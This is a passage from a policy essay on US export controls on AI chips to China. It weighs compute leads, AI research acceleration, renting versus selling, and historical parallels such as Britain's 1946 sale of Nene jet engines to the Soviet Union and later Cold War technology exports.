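Before 2022, American policy mostly aimed to keep a fixed gap. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead, and that the first Trump administration's 2018 restrictions on Chinese chip producers covered only a limited set of the newest equipment. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the change in a speech on 16 September 2022 (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He described the old policy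 as a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said the strategic environment had changed, and that the country had to keep the largest lead it could in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Sullivan's reason was that computing is a "force multiplier" that speeds up progress in many other fields. He also said export controls had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, which he took as proof that controls could harm an adversary as well as serve as a preventive tool. The weakness of his rule that the lead should be "as large as possible" is that it gives officials no way to decide when a larger lead is no longer worth the lost revenue or allied goodwill.

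The Biden administration pursued the largest possible lead by setting a performance threshold and then tightening it, as Phillips-Robins and Tan describe. The second Trump administration has gone back toward a fixed gap. It reportedly planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", and Lutnick used the same logic to defend the H20, calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

In the Council on Foreign Relations collection, Chris McGuire objects to selling older chips because a buyer can combine large numbers of them into a world-class data center. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have about a 1.5-fold advantage in training over clusters of the H200's generation, so a Chinese lab with enough of the older chips could build an equally capable training computer for about 50 percent more money. For inference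 the two are often nearly equal, though Blackwell is up to five times better at the work that suits it best. A rule that limits only the quality of each chip therefore leaves a large loophole for a well-funded buyer.

Some proposals apply the fixed gap to total compute instead. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, would allow chip sales to China only while American data centers have at least ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a ratio of eight or nine to one, and would also allow only chips that match those China already makes in large numbers. They put the current ratio between nine and twelve. Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of compute suggest about seven, which would rule out all sales under Moolenaar's plan. Estimates differ even for a single company's output. The Trump administration estimated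 that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000.

### How computing power becomes capability

Chips do not win contests by themselves. Developers turn them into AI capability in three ways, and a shortage hurts each of them differently.

Training needs many chips in one place, or at least closely linked. The largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the newest chips, according to Phillips-Robins. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer whose stock of chips stays the same soon can't compete. A country's total computing capacity can hide a lack of large clusters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

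Large-scale use of a model requires chips for as long as the service runs. A country with more chips can serve more customers or run more copies of a model on its own problems. A shortage limits how much work the model can do, though it doesn't make the model worse.

The third use, research, gets less attention. Developers test new designs and training methods on smaller models before they commit to a big training run, and a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models.

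These uses reinforce one another. Better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more chips and research. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so the American labs have more to reinvest.

The American lead in finished models is surprisingly short. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs have about seven times the compute of their Chinese counterparts and lead them by six to nine months. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China that the best Chinese models lag by "several months or more". Both estimates of the lead are rough, because the gap varies by task and comparisons of public models leave out those the labs haven't released.

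The gap may also not yet reflect the full effect of the controls, because chips last for several years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the tighter rules of 2023. If so, Chinese labs have been keeping up with the help of chips they bought earlier, and could fall further behind as those chips wear out. They may instead have learned to get more from each chip, in which case the gap will stay where it is.

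### Why a lead of months could be enough

A six-month lead would hardly matter if AI progressed at a steady pace. It could be decisive, the argument goes, if AI systems can do much of the work of AI researchers. Progress would then speed up, producing better systems, which would speed it up again. The leader might pull far ahead in the few months before its rival reached the same point.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead when its AI doubles the pace of its research. In the eight months its rival needs to reach that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. If the rival then doubles its pace too, it still reaches every milestone eight months late, but the gap in progress stays at 16 months' worth. With a tenfold speedup, the gap would be 80 months' worth, or nearly seven years.

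The example assumes that the rival can run as many AI researchers as the leader. But the number of AI researchers it can run, unlike the number of people it can hire, is limited by its chips. A rival with a seventh of the compute would run fewer copies and fewer experiments, so its speedup would probably be smaller and it would fall behind in calendar time as well. This is the strongest reason to think that a lead in chips could become decisive.

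The best evidence that such a speedup has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, a leading American developer, gave it unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

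Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, a country six to nine months behind could face a rival whose abilities it cannot counter.

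This evidence should be treated with caution. It comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. The change could mean that events are moving faster than expected, or that the forecasting method is unreliable.

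Lifland and colleagues also think that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps its weights. A theft would immediately erase much of the lead in models, but China would still need chips to run what it had stolen. If they are right, the lead in compute is more durable than the lead in models. They recommend a pause in frontier development and an international agreement, so one can accept their forecast without supporting a race.

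### Why the lead may not decide much

The speedup may not extend to all research. METR's other November study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI was still improving exponentially at tasks with checkable results. But the same tests included work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers that a computer can check. If humans still have to choose good research directions, the feedback loop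 will be slower than the coding results suggest.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

Even if the compute needed to run a task falls only 9-fold a year, a task that takes seven units today will take one unit in about 11 months. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute could then do as much of that work as the leader can today. This holds only if the rival's models are equally efficient, and the 9-fold rate applies to running models, not training them. The leader's compute becomes more productive too. Falling compute requirements therefore help the rival most when it needs to reach a certain level of capability, such as a model good enough to guide a drone, and much less when the result depends on who is ahead, as when one side's AI looks for weaknesses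 in software that the other side's AI is trying to protect.

Followers also know which approaches worked and need not repeat the ones that failed. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify these open-weight models. A secret can give a longer lead, but Lifland and colleagues' worry about theft suggests that a lab may not be able to keep one.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first is the right goal. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly by spreading across the economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it applied machine tools and standardized parts in many more industries. In the 1980s many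 people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of Japan's strength in electronics. Ding attributes its failure to do so to the wider use of computers in American business. In his account, the country that gains most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to use a technology, which takes decades.

If Ding is right, a lead of six to nine months in the best models will have little effect on national power. China's government seems to take adoption seriously. Chan notes that its "AI Plus" program promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare and government services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on kinds of progress other than advancing the frontier, partly because of the constraints on their industry. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

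Ding's argument supports chip sales less than it may appear to. Wide adoption also needs compute, since every factory and hospital that uses a large model needs chips somewhere to run it. If adoption matters most, the number of chips China has matters more than whether they are the newest, and selling it millions of older chips could help it more than selling it a few thousand of the best. His cases also involve technologies that people had to learn to use. An AI system that could do most office work without a trained operator might spread much faster than electricity did, though companies would still have to trust it and reorganize around it.

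### Evidence that would decide between them

The AI Futures Project's forecast can soon be tested. If AI cannot replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the case that a short lead can be decisive will be much weaker. Progress on tasks that computers can't check, such as designing a useful evaluation, would be earlier evidence for the forecast. The forecast would also be easier to judge if other labs gave METR the access that Anthropic did, and if METR could publish more of what it saw.

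The gap between American and Chinese models is also worth tracking, but it is better measured by ability than in months. In the arithmetic above, the rival stays eight months behind while the difference in ability doubles. Researchers would need to give both countries' best models the same hard tasks over time and compare the results. If the difference grows as American labs automate their research, compute is probably turning into a lasting lead. If Chinese labs keep pace with a seventh of the compute, chips matter less than Sobolik supposes.

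Ding's argument would gain support if the countries and companies that use AI most widely grew faster than those that merely have the best models. Such data will take years to collect, and Washington has to decide on export licences before then. At present the American lead in compute is large, and the evidence that it is decisive is serious but comes mostly from one laboratory. That is enough reason for the United States to demand a lot in return for giving up the lead, but not enough to show that it should refuse any trade.

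## What is handed over: a product, its use or the ability to make it

How much the United States should ask for in return depends partly on what it hands over. A seller can give up four different things:

- A finished product, such as an engine or a chip, works for the buyer until it wears out.
- Temporary use, such as rented computing power, ends when the contract does or when the seller stops it.
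- The tools to make a product let the buyer turn out new ones for as long as the machines run.
- Know-how is the knowledge needed to make the product well, such as drawings, test data, recipes for alloys and the experience of engineers. The seller cannot take it back.

A buyer may gain know-how that the contract doesn't mention, because engineers can learn from a product by taking it apart. British politicians argued for years about how much know-how the Soviet Union gained from 55 jet engines it bought from Rolls-Royce.

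### The sale of the Nene and the Derwent

Britain came out of the Second World War deep in debt but well ahead in jet engines. Clement Attlee's Labour government offered to sell any Royal Air Force plane to any country that could pay, according to *The Comet Affair*, a history of British engine exports in Air & Space magazine. The Air Ministry saw little danger in this because Rolls-Royce was already working on much more powerful engines and expected to "keep several steps ahead" of any customer. Some officials use the same reasoning to support letting China buy older chips as newer ones come out.

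In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered 20 Nene and Derwent jet engines without any earlier inquiry. It warned that a refusal could damage relations further and end Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber. It also asked for the manufacturing rights. A. R. W. Low, a junior Conservative minister, described the British response in a parliamentary debate in June 1953 (Hansard, 1953). In July 1946 Attlee's Labour government classified the manufacturing rights to all jet engines as secret and kept them from the Russians. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for some months on security grounds, but granted it that autumn under Soviet pressure.

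Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, had warned Attlee that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years. According to Air & Space, he burst out at one meeting, "How mad we are!" Attlee still felt he had to approve the sale.

George Strauss, Labour's Minister of Supply, later told the House of Commons that Rolls-Royce got permission in September 1946 to sell ten Nenes and in March 1947 to sell 15 more (Hansard, 1948). With 30 Derwents, that made 55 engines. Low said the deliveries ran from December 1946 to January 1948, while Strauss put them all in 1947. The government banned further exports of aircraft engines to the Soviet Union in March 1948. When an MP asked why the policy had changed, Strauss said one reason was that the government had not completed its inquiries. By February 1949 he was ruling out the sale of any type of jet engine to Russia (Hansard, 1949).

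The ban did not stop the copying. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), an aviation enthusiast's history, dates the secret Soviet decision to copy both engines to 15 February 1947, before most of the engines had left England. The fighter designer Artem Mikoyan and the engine designer Vladimir Klimov had toured British factories two months earlier. Mikoyan's fighter, the MiG-15, first flew at the end of 1947. Low told Parliament that by October 1949 Soviet squadrons were flying the MiG-15 and Soviet factories were mass-producing its engine, an almost exact copy of the Nene.

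The MiG-15 then fought American and British forces in the Korean War. It flew about 100 miles an hour faster than the American F-80C, and only the newer F-86 could match it. In November 1951 Nigel Birch, an air minister, reported that captured MiG engines were copies of the Nene and that the Soviets had given some of them more thrust, according to Hansard (1951). General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that year that the Soviet version was "superior to any jet engine we have today". American pilots still shot down more planes than they lost, which may have been due to better training and command, according to Air & Space.

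### How much of the lead Britain lost

Duncan Sandys, the Conservative Minister of Supply, gave the official estimate in April 1953. He thought the sale had cut Britain's technical lead by about two years and had handed the Soviets two years of development work "on a plate" (Hansard, 1953). In June, Low gave the underlying figures, saying that Britain's lead in this type of engine had fallen from about five years in 1946 to three years or less by 1949.

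On those figures, the Soviets covered five years of British progress in three. That fits the known dates, since in 1949 they were mass-producing an engine that Britain had offered for sale in 1946. How much of the gain came from the sale is harder to establish, because neither minister explained how officials had estimated what the Soviets would have achieved without it.

The figures also cover only part of jet technology. The Nene and Derwent were centrifugal engines, which compress air by flinging it outward with a spinning wheel. By 1949 British designers had moved on to what Low called "other lines", chiefly axial-flow engines, which pass the air straight through and are more efficient. A smaller lead in centrifugal engines therefore mattered less to Britain.

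Both ministers belonged to the party that had been in opposition when Attlee approved the sale, and they used the sale to attack Labour. But both Sandys and Low rejected a Conservative councillor's claim that improvements made in British factories reached Russian engines within a month. Two Labour politicians had disputed the harm in 1951. Emanuel Shinwell said intelligence experts had told him the opposite of what Birch reported, and Arthur Woodburn said experts at the Ministry of Supply had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the engines. The captured copies are strong evidence that Woodburn's experts were wrong. The officials' estimate of two years is plausible, but they had a motive to make it large.

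Even a two-year delay could have mattered a great deal. If the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons in October 1951 instead of October 1949, United Nations pilots would not have faced it in the first 16 months of the Korean War.

### The defences of the sale

Strauss's standard answer to critics was that the engines were not on the secret list. He gave it in 1948 and again in March 1951, when MPs were already asking about the MiGs in Korea, according to Hansard (1951). Low replied that this list governed information. When the government put an engine on the open list, people could publish its characteristics and performance, but its drawings and manufacturing data normally stayed secret. The exporter still needed a licence, which the government could refuse for any country. Low was right about this, because an engineer who has the engine on a workbench knows much more about it than a foreign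 attaché who reads its thrust in a magazine.

George Wigg, the Labour MP who had called the debate, pointed out that the Conservatives were no stricter. They had put later and more powerful Derwents on the open list, and Britain was selling Nenes to Pakistan. Wigg called such exports "a calculated risk" that a country had to take if it wanted to keep an arms industry. The half-hour debate ended before Low had finished answering.

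Labour's defenders also said that the Soviets could have managed without Britain. The Soviets had captured German jet technology at the end of the war, and Wigg thought they might have developed the Messerschmitt prototypes. Low answered that they had in fact learned from the Nene. That is weak evidence that they needed it, because once they had bought a good engine they had no reason to keep working on worse ones. The state of Soviet engines in 1947 is better evidence. The two types in production, both copies of German designs, were too weak for the new fighters, and a Soviet design, the TR-1, had also failed, according to Placha Hetman. The Soviets would probably have built a good engine eventually, but the MiG-15 needed one in 1947.

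Wigg, who was not an engineer, said the engineers he had consulted all told him that know-how was the real secret, and that the Russicans could not get it by getting the engine. Another Labour MP said the aircraft industry had assured a parliamentary committee that the sale gave away no technical secrets. The engineers were partly right, because the missing know-how made the Soviet copy of the Derwent worse but did not prevent it. Soviet factories lacked Nimonic 80, the British alloy that kept turbine blades from stretching in the heat, and the copy gave about a tenth less thrust than the original, but it passed its official tests in September 1948. Placha Hetman also writes that Soviet intelligence had obtained documents on the engines, so the copyists may have learned from more than the hardware.

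Some people claimed that the sale had even helped Britain, by diverting the Soviets from the more advanced axial-flow engines they had taken from Germany. Low said he could find no justification for this claim, and no sign that British experts had recommended the sale for that reason in 1946. He was too dismissive of the claim itself. The Soviet designer Alexander Mikulin built and tested an axial-flow engine in 1946 and 1947, but it failed repeatedly, and he appears to have dropped it when the Nene became available. But he then turned to a more powerful engine, and by 1954 the Soviets had large axial-flow engines in service. At best, Britain had delayed a future Soviet engine by supplying a good one just before a war.

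Finally, Wigg said it was "political dishonesty" to judge the decisions of 1946 by the knowledge of 1953. The Second World War had ended only a year before, and people hoped for peace. Low pointed to Winston Churchill's speech at Fulton, Missouri, in March 1946, which had warned of Soviet intentions before Attlee approved the sale. Bevin's warning is a stronger reply, because it came from inside the government and concerned these engines. If anything, Bevin overestimated how long the Soviets would need. Nobody in London could have foreseen the Korean War, but ministers knew that the Soviets might copy the engines and that relations were getting worse.

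### Selling a plane while guarding its engine

The Nene affair made it harder for Britain to export the de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner. The Comet's second version used the Avon, an axial-flow Rolls-Royce engine. American officials feared that Soviet agents would steal an Avon from a careless foreign airline and use copies to power bombers that could reach the United States.

Churchill's government tried to sell the use of the engine without the know-how. Under its safeguards, no Comet could fly to or over Communist territory. For an engine's first 18 months in service, British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British soil. Spare engines would travel in British ships, and any that had to be kept abroad would be stored in buildings the British owned and supervised. Officials considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the only key to someone at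 the embassy, but decided this was excessive.

Washington was not satisfied, because the plan relied on airlines that cared more about profit than security. But one of the American negotiators admitted to the British ambassador that they were also under pressure from American planemakers, who had yet to fly a prototype jetliner and could gain if Britain refused to sell its jets.

The historian Jeffrey Engel has written extensively about this quarrel between allies. *We are not concerned who the buyer is* (Engel 2000) argues that the Comet negotiations worsened London's view of the United States. *The Surly Bonds* (Engel 2005) begins with the sales to the Soviet Union and finds that disagreements over strategic technology seriously held back aircraft makers, especially British ones. On this view, a seller has to take its allies' reaction into account. After the Nene sale, Robert Lovett, the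 US Under Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that another such deal could have far-reaching effects on relations between the two governments.

The same kind of export can be a serious mistake or nearly harmless, depending on how advanced the buyer's own technology already is. According to Air & Space, the MiG-15 would never have had a realistic chance of controlling the skies over Korea without a British-built engine. The 1946 sale gave the Soviets a good engine at a time when their own had failed. By 1954, an Avon would have taught them little. At that year's May Day parade in Moscow, Western spies filmed new Soviet bombers with axial-flow engines that appeared to be far more powerful than the Avon, and Air & Space concludes that the Soviets had never needed to steal one.

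### What a chip hands over

The Soviets gained almost nothing from the British engines as equipment. A MiG-15 has one engine, so the 25 Nenes could have powered 25 fighters. By 1950 Soviet factories were building that many MiG-15s in less than four days, at a rate of more than 200 a month. Nearly all the harm came from what Soviet engineers learned, and they could probably have learned as much from a handful of engines as from all 55.

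AI chips are hard to copy, mostly because they are hard to manufacture. In *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS during the Biden administration, Gregory Allen estimated that Chinese chip designers had been perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the controls of October 2022. He put China's makers of chipmaking equipment more than 15 years behind. An engineer who takes an H200 apart may learn something about its design, but would still lack the machines needed to make another.

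The chip does provide computing power from the day someone installs it, so the number sold matters far more for chips than it did for engines. A cap on quantity, such as the one in the H200 rule, limits what China gains from the H200 but would have been nearly useless for the Nene. Stopping sales also works better for chips because the buyer's stock ages, whereas the Soviets kept everything they had learned when Britain banned sales in March 1948.

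A simplified example shows how the value of a product, of its use and of the tools to make it changes over time. Suppose a seller can offer a rival 100,000 chips that last five years, a one-year rental of 100,000 chips, or equipment that starts up after a year and then makes 50,000 chips a year for ten years. A chip-year is one chip working for one year.

| What the rival gets | Chip-years in the first two years | Chip-years in total |
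|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| A one-year rental of 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Equipment to make 50,000 chips a year | 25,000 | 2,500,000 |

The equipment eventually gives the rival five times as much computing as the purchased chips, but it takes about five and a half years to pull ahead. A government should therefore worry most about the chips if it fears a war within two years, and about the equipment if it expects a rivalry lasting decades. The example somewhat overstates the equipment's value, because chips improve quickly and an old production line makes outdated chips.

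### The controls on chipmaking equipment

The American rules of October 2022 covered both the chips and the equipment to make them. When BIS tightened the rules a year later, it said it wanted to restrict China's ability both to buy and to make certain high-end chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

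According to Allen, BIS controlled chips and chipmaking machines together because China planned to buy American AI chips for the time being and replace them with its own as soon as possible. China could have bought the machines and built replacements if only chips were banned, or kept buying the chips if only machines were banned. China had announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for its chip industry in 2014, and the next year its *Made in China 2025* plan aimed to replace imports in key industries. Allen concluded that the controls did not cause China's drive for independence and that selling more chips would not end it.

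Controlling the equipment is feasible because few countries make it. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands accounted for nearly 90 percent of world sales when Allen wrote. A chip factory needs nearly a dozen types of extremely complicated machines, and lacking one type can hold up the whole production line. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US jurisdiction over equipment made abroad.

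The policy depends on those allies, whose rules differ from the American ones. A Senate bill would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). As with the Comet, an ally may suspect that the stricter country is protecting its own companies. If one ally keeps selling a type of machine, the others lose the business and China still gets the machine.

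The controls seem to have slowed China's chip industry without stopping it. Huawei expects to match the H200 in late 2027, so Allen's claim that China "could spend a trillion dollars and still fail" to rebuild this supply chain now looks too confident.

Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license the H200 while still restricting the machines used to make chips. Attlee's government did much the same in July 1946, when it kept the manufacturing rights secret and then sold the engines. That approach failed because Soviet engineers learned most of what they needed from the engines. It works better for chips, which are of little help to a factory without the right equipment. But it protects only America's future lead in manufacturing, and buyers still get the H200s' computing power in the meantime.

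A company can also use chipmaking tools without owning them, by sending its design to a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it has not approved is a controlled chip for data centers, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Without such a rule, a Chinese designer could get around the ban on equipment by having a foreign factory make its chips. The rule of November 2026 narrows the ways a manufacturer can overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

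### Renting computing power

Until this autumn, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not consider this an export because the chips stayed where they were.

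BIS had already restricted some other ways of getting access to advanced chips. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to ship them to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company's data center is in another country. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). The H200 rule of January 2026 made sales of the chip subject to conditions on its use. Buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and applicants must list remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places, according to BIS. But a Chinese company could still rent access to chips in, say, a Malaysian data center that belonged to someone else.

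Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, made this gap a political issue. It uses chips in Southeast Asia to provide computing power to Chinese companies, and investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its remote-access rule. It said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the purpose was to bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments.

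The rule controls the supply of chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Russia and Iran.

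Computing power counts as significant when its total processing performance exceeds 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. That many chips is plenty to run a small company's service but far too few to train a leading model, which takes tens of thousands.

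BIS wrote the rule to make evasion harder. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also applies if a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. And it covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

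*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers, chip exporters and foreign manufacturers must check who their customers are, including whether they are indirectly owned from the embargoed countries. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Many sales to companies with American headquarters are excluded, according to Morrison Foerster.

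A Chinese company could still rent up to 760 chips' worth of computing from each of several unconnected data centers. It could use this computing to answer customers' questions, but chips that aren't linked across data centers are of little use for training a large model. This fits the rule's stated aim of keeping companies in these countries from training advanced models on American chips.

The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. The weights contain much of what a developer's spending on chips and research produced. They resemble know-how more than a product, because the owner cannot take back a copy once someone has made it.

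### Whether renting is safer than selling

If the United States has to let China use some American chips, there is a good argument for renting them out rather than selling them. The hardware stays outside China, and the operator can see who the customers are. The operator can also cut off access within hours if relations break down, whereas a chip in a Beijing data center would keep working through a war over Taiwan.

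How useful it is to be able to end a rental depends on what the customer does with the chips. A company that rents them to run a model loses the service when the operator cuts it off, but one that rents them to train a model can download the weights and keep the model. Ending the rental then only prevents further training. For training, a year's rental gives the customer nearly as much as owning the chips for that year.

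The seller also has to be willing to cut the customer off. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024. If Trump's explanation is right, concern for good relations with Beijing had already delayed a restriction on one supplier in peacetime. Washington could expect the same pressure whenever it considered cutting off a Chinese customer. It also has less direct control over a data center in Malaysia than over one in Virginia.

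## How purchased technology becomes military power

Sobolik's fifth premise is that the rival will use the chips against the seller. That is easy to assert about almost any product, because armies need trucks, computers and synthetic rubber as well as missiles. To show that a particular sale does military harm, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The product reaches a military user or someone who works for one.
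2. That user can absorb it, which means using it well and perhaps copying or improving it.
3. It makes a weapon or a military operation better.
4. The improvement would not have come without the sale, or would have come later.

The argument fails if any of its four steps is false. A critic who is 80 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That may still justify refusing a sale if the possible harm is very large. The evidence for all four steps is unusually good for the Nene engines, but most sales are harder to judge.

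The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, sorted exports to communist countries by the military risk they carried. The table gives one example of each kind from OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979).

| What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|
| Military technology for a weapon it could not otherwise build | Nuclear weapon designs in the 1940s |
| Civilian technology that could help it build such a weapon | Precision grinding machines |
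| Military technology that improves something it already makes | Methods of producing naval reactors |
| Civilian technology that could improve its existing military production | A truck factory |
| Civilian technology that frees resources for the military | A fertilizer plant |

The United States and its allies broadly agreed on protecting military technology, and OTA thought that blocking goods such as fertilizer plants was impractical. The hard decisions were about civilian technology with a possible military use, a category that includes AI chips.

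### The ball-bearing grinders

In August 1972 the US Commerce Department approved the sale to the Soviet Union of 168 precision grinding machines made by the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont. Factories used them to make miniature ball bearings, which go into commercial aircraft and the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union began flight tests of missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Critics, including a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, charged that the Soviet Union could not have put these missiles into production without imported grinders.

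Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the research organization RAND, drew on Soviet newspapers to examine the case. The Soviet Union needed better grinders. Its workers finished the bearings largely by hand, and inspectors rejected a high proportion of them. But American intelligence agencies concluded that Bryant's machines had arrived too late to be crucial in developing the new missiles. The Soviets already had similar machines from other countries, and some American firms had moved on to more precise Japanese ones.

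The critics' argument about quantity was stronger. Edwin Speaker of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1976 that the Soviets had flown reasonably good gyroscopes in missiles before the sale. He added that making enough of them for even one missile program would take the full capacity of a fairly large national industry. Extra grinders could therefore have sped up production even if they did not improve the design. Gustafson could not rule out a military benefit from imported grinders in general, but he suspected that civilian customers, who had been getting second-rate bearings, gained the most.

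The critics were also explaining an improvement in Soviet missile accuracy that was smaller than they believed. In the 1970s many Americans thought Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Podvig used Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) to show that American estimates had substantially overstated the missiles' accuracy. The bearings may still have made the missiles somewhat better, but they did not give the Soviet Union the first-strike force that Washington feared.

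In the late 1960s, Bryant's president toured the Il'ich factory in Leningrad and told his hosts that they could not copy his machines even with a full set of drawings, because they lacked the equipment, materials and staff. By about 1974 the factory had two Bryant machines, two exact copies and two machines of its own design, and all six passed an official test. A second Leningrad factory joined production in 1978, and the two factories reportedly made 209 grinders that year and 234 in 1979, for a total more than twice the number in the entire Bryant sale.

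These figures come from Soviet newspapers, which had a reason to boast. Gustafson attributed the success mainly to money and political attention from Moscow. Officials there had decided in 1971, before the sale, to try again to build such machines. The two exact copies suggest that Soviet engineers also learned something from the American hardware.

### The Kama River truck plant

In the 1970s the Soviet Union equipped a huge truck factory on the Kama River with machinery from several Western countries. American critics objected that the factory would supply the Soviet army, and later that its trucks had carried troops into Afghanistan.

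They were right that the equipment had a military use. OTA reported in 1979 that the Soviets had altered some of it to produce military vehicles. Soviet industry could also absorb it. OTA found that the country used imports most productively in industries with well-established technologies, and that Western equipment had helped its vehicle industry expand. An army with more trucks can move more troops and ammunition.

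The fourth step is the weak point. Soviet factories already made army trucks, and the army had first claim to their output. Gustafson thought the record of Soviet military spending was consistent with the armed forces getting what they needed and everyone else sharing the rest. If he was right, refusing to sell the machinery would mostly have left farms and building sites short of trucks. The army could still have benefited from the machinery in a long war, when it would have needed more trucks than the older factories could make.

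The same rule weakens the argument that civilian imports free resources for the military. Gustafson found no evidence that the Soviets would have spent less on weapons if they had bought less Western technology. Some experts thought such imports tied up resources, because each ruble of foreign equipment required about five rubles of spending on buildings, supporting equipment and training.

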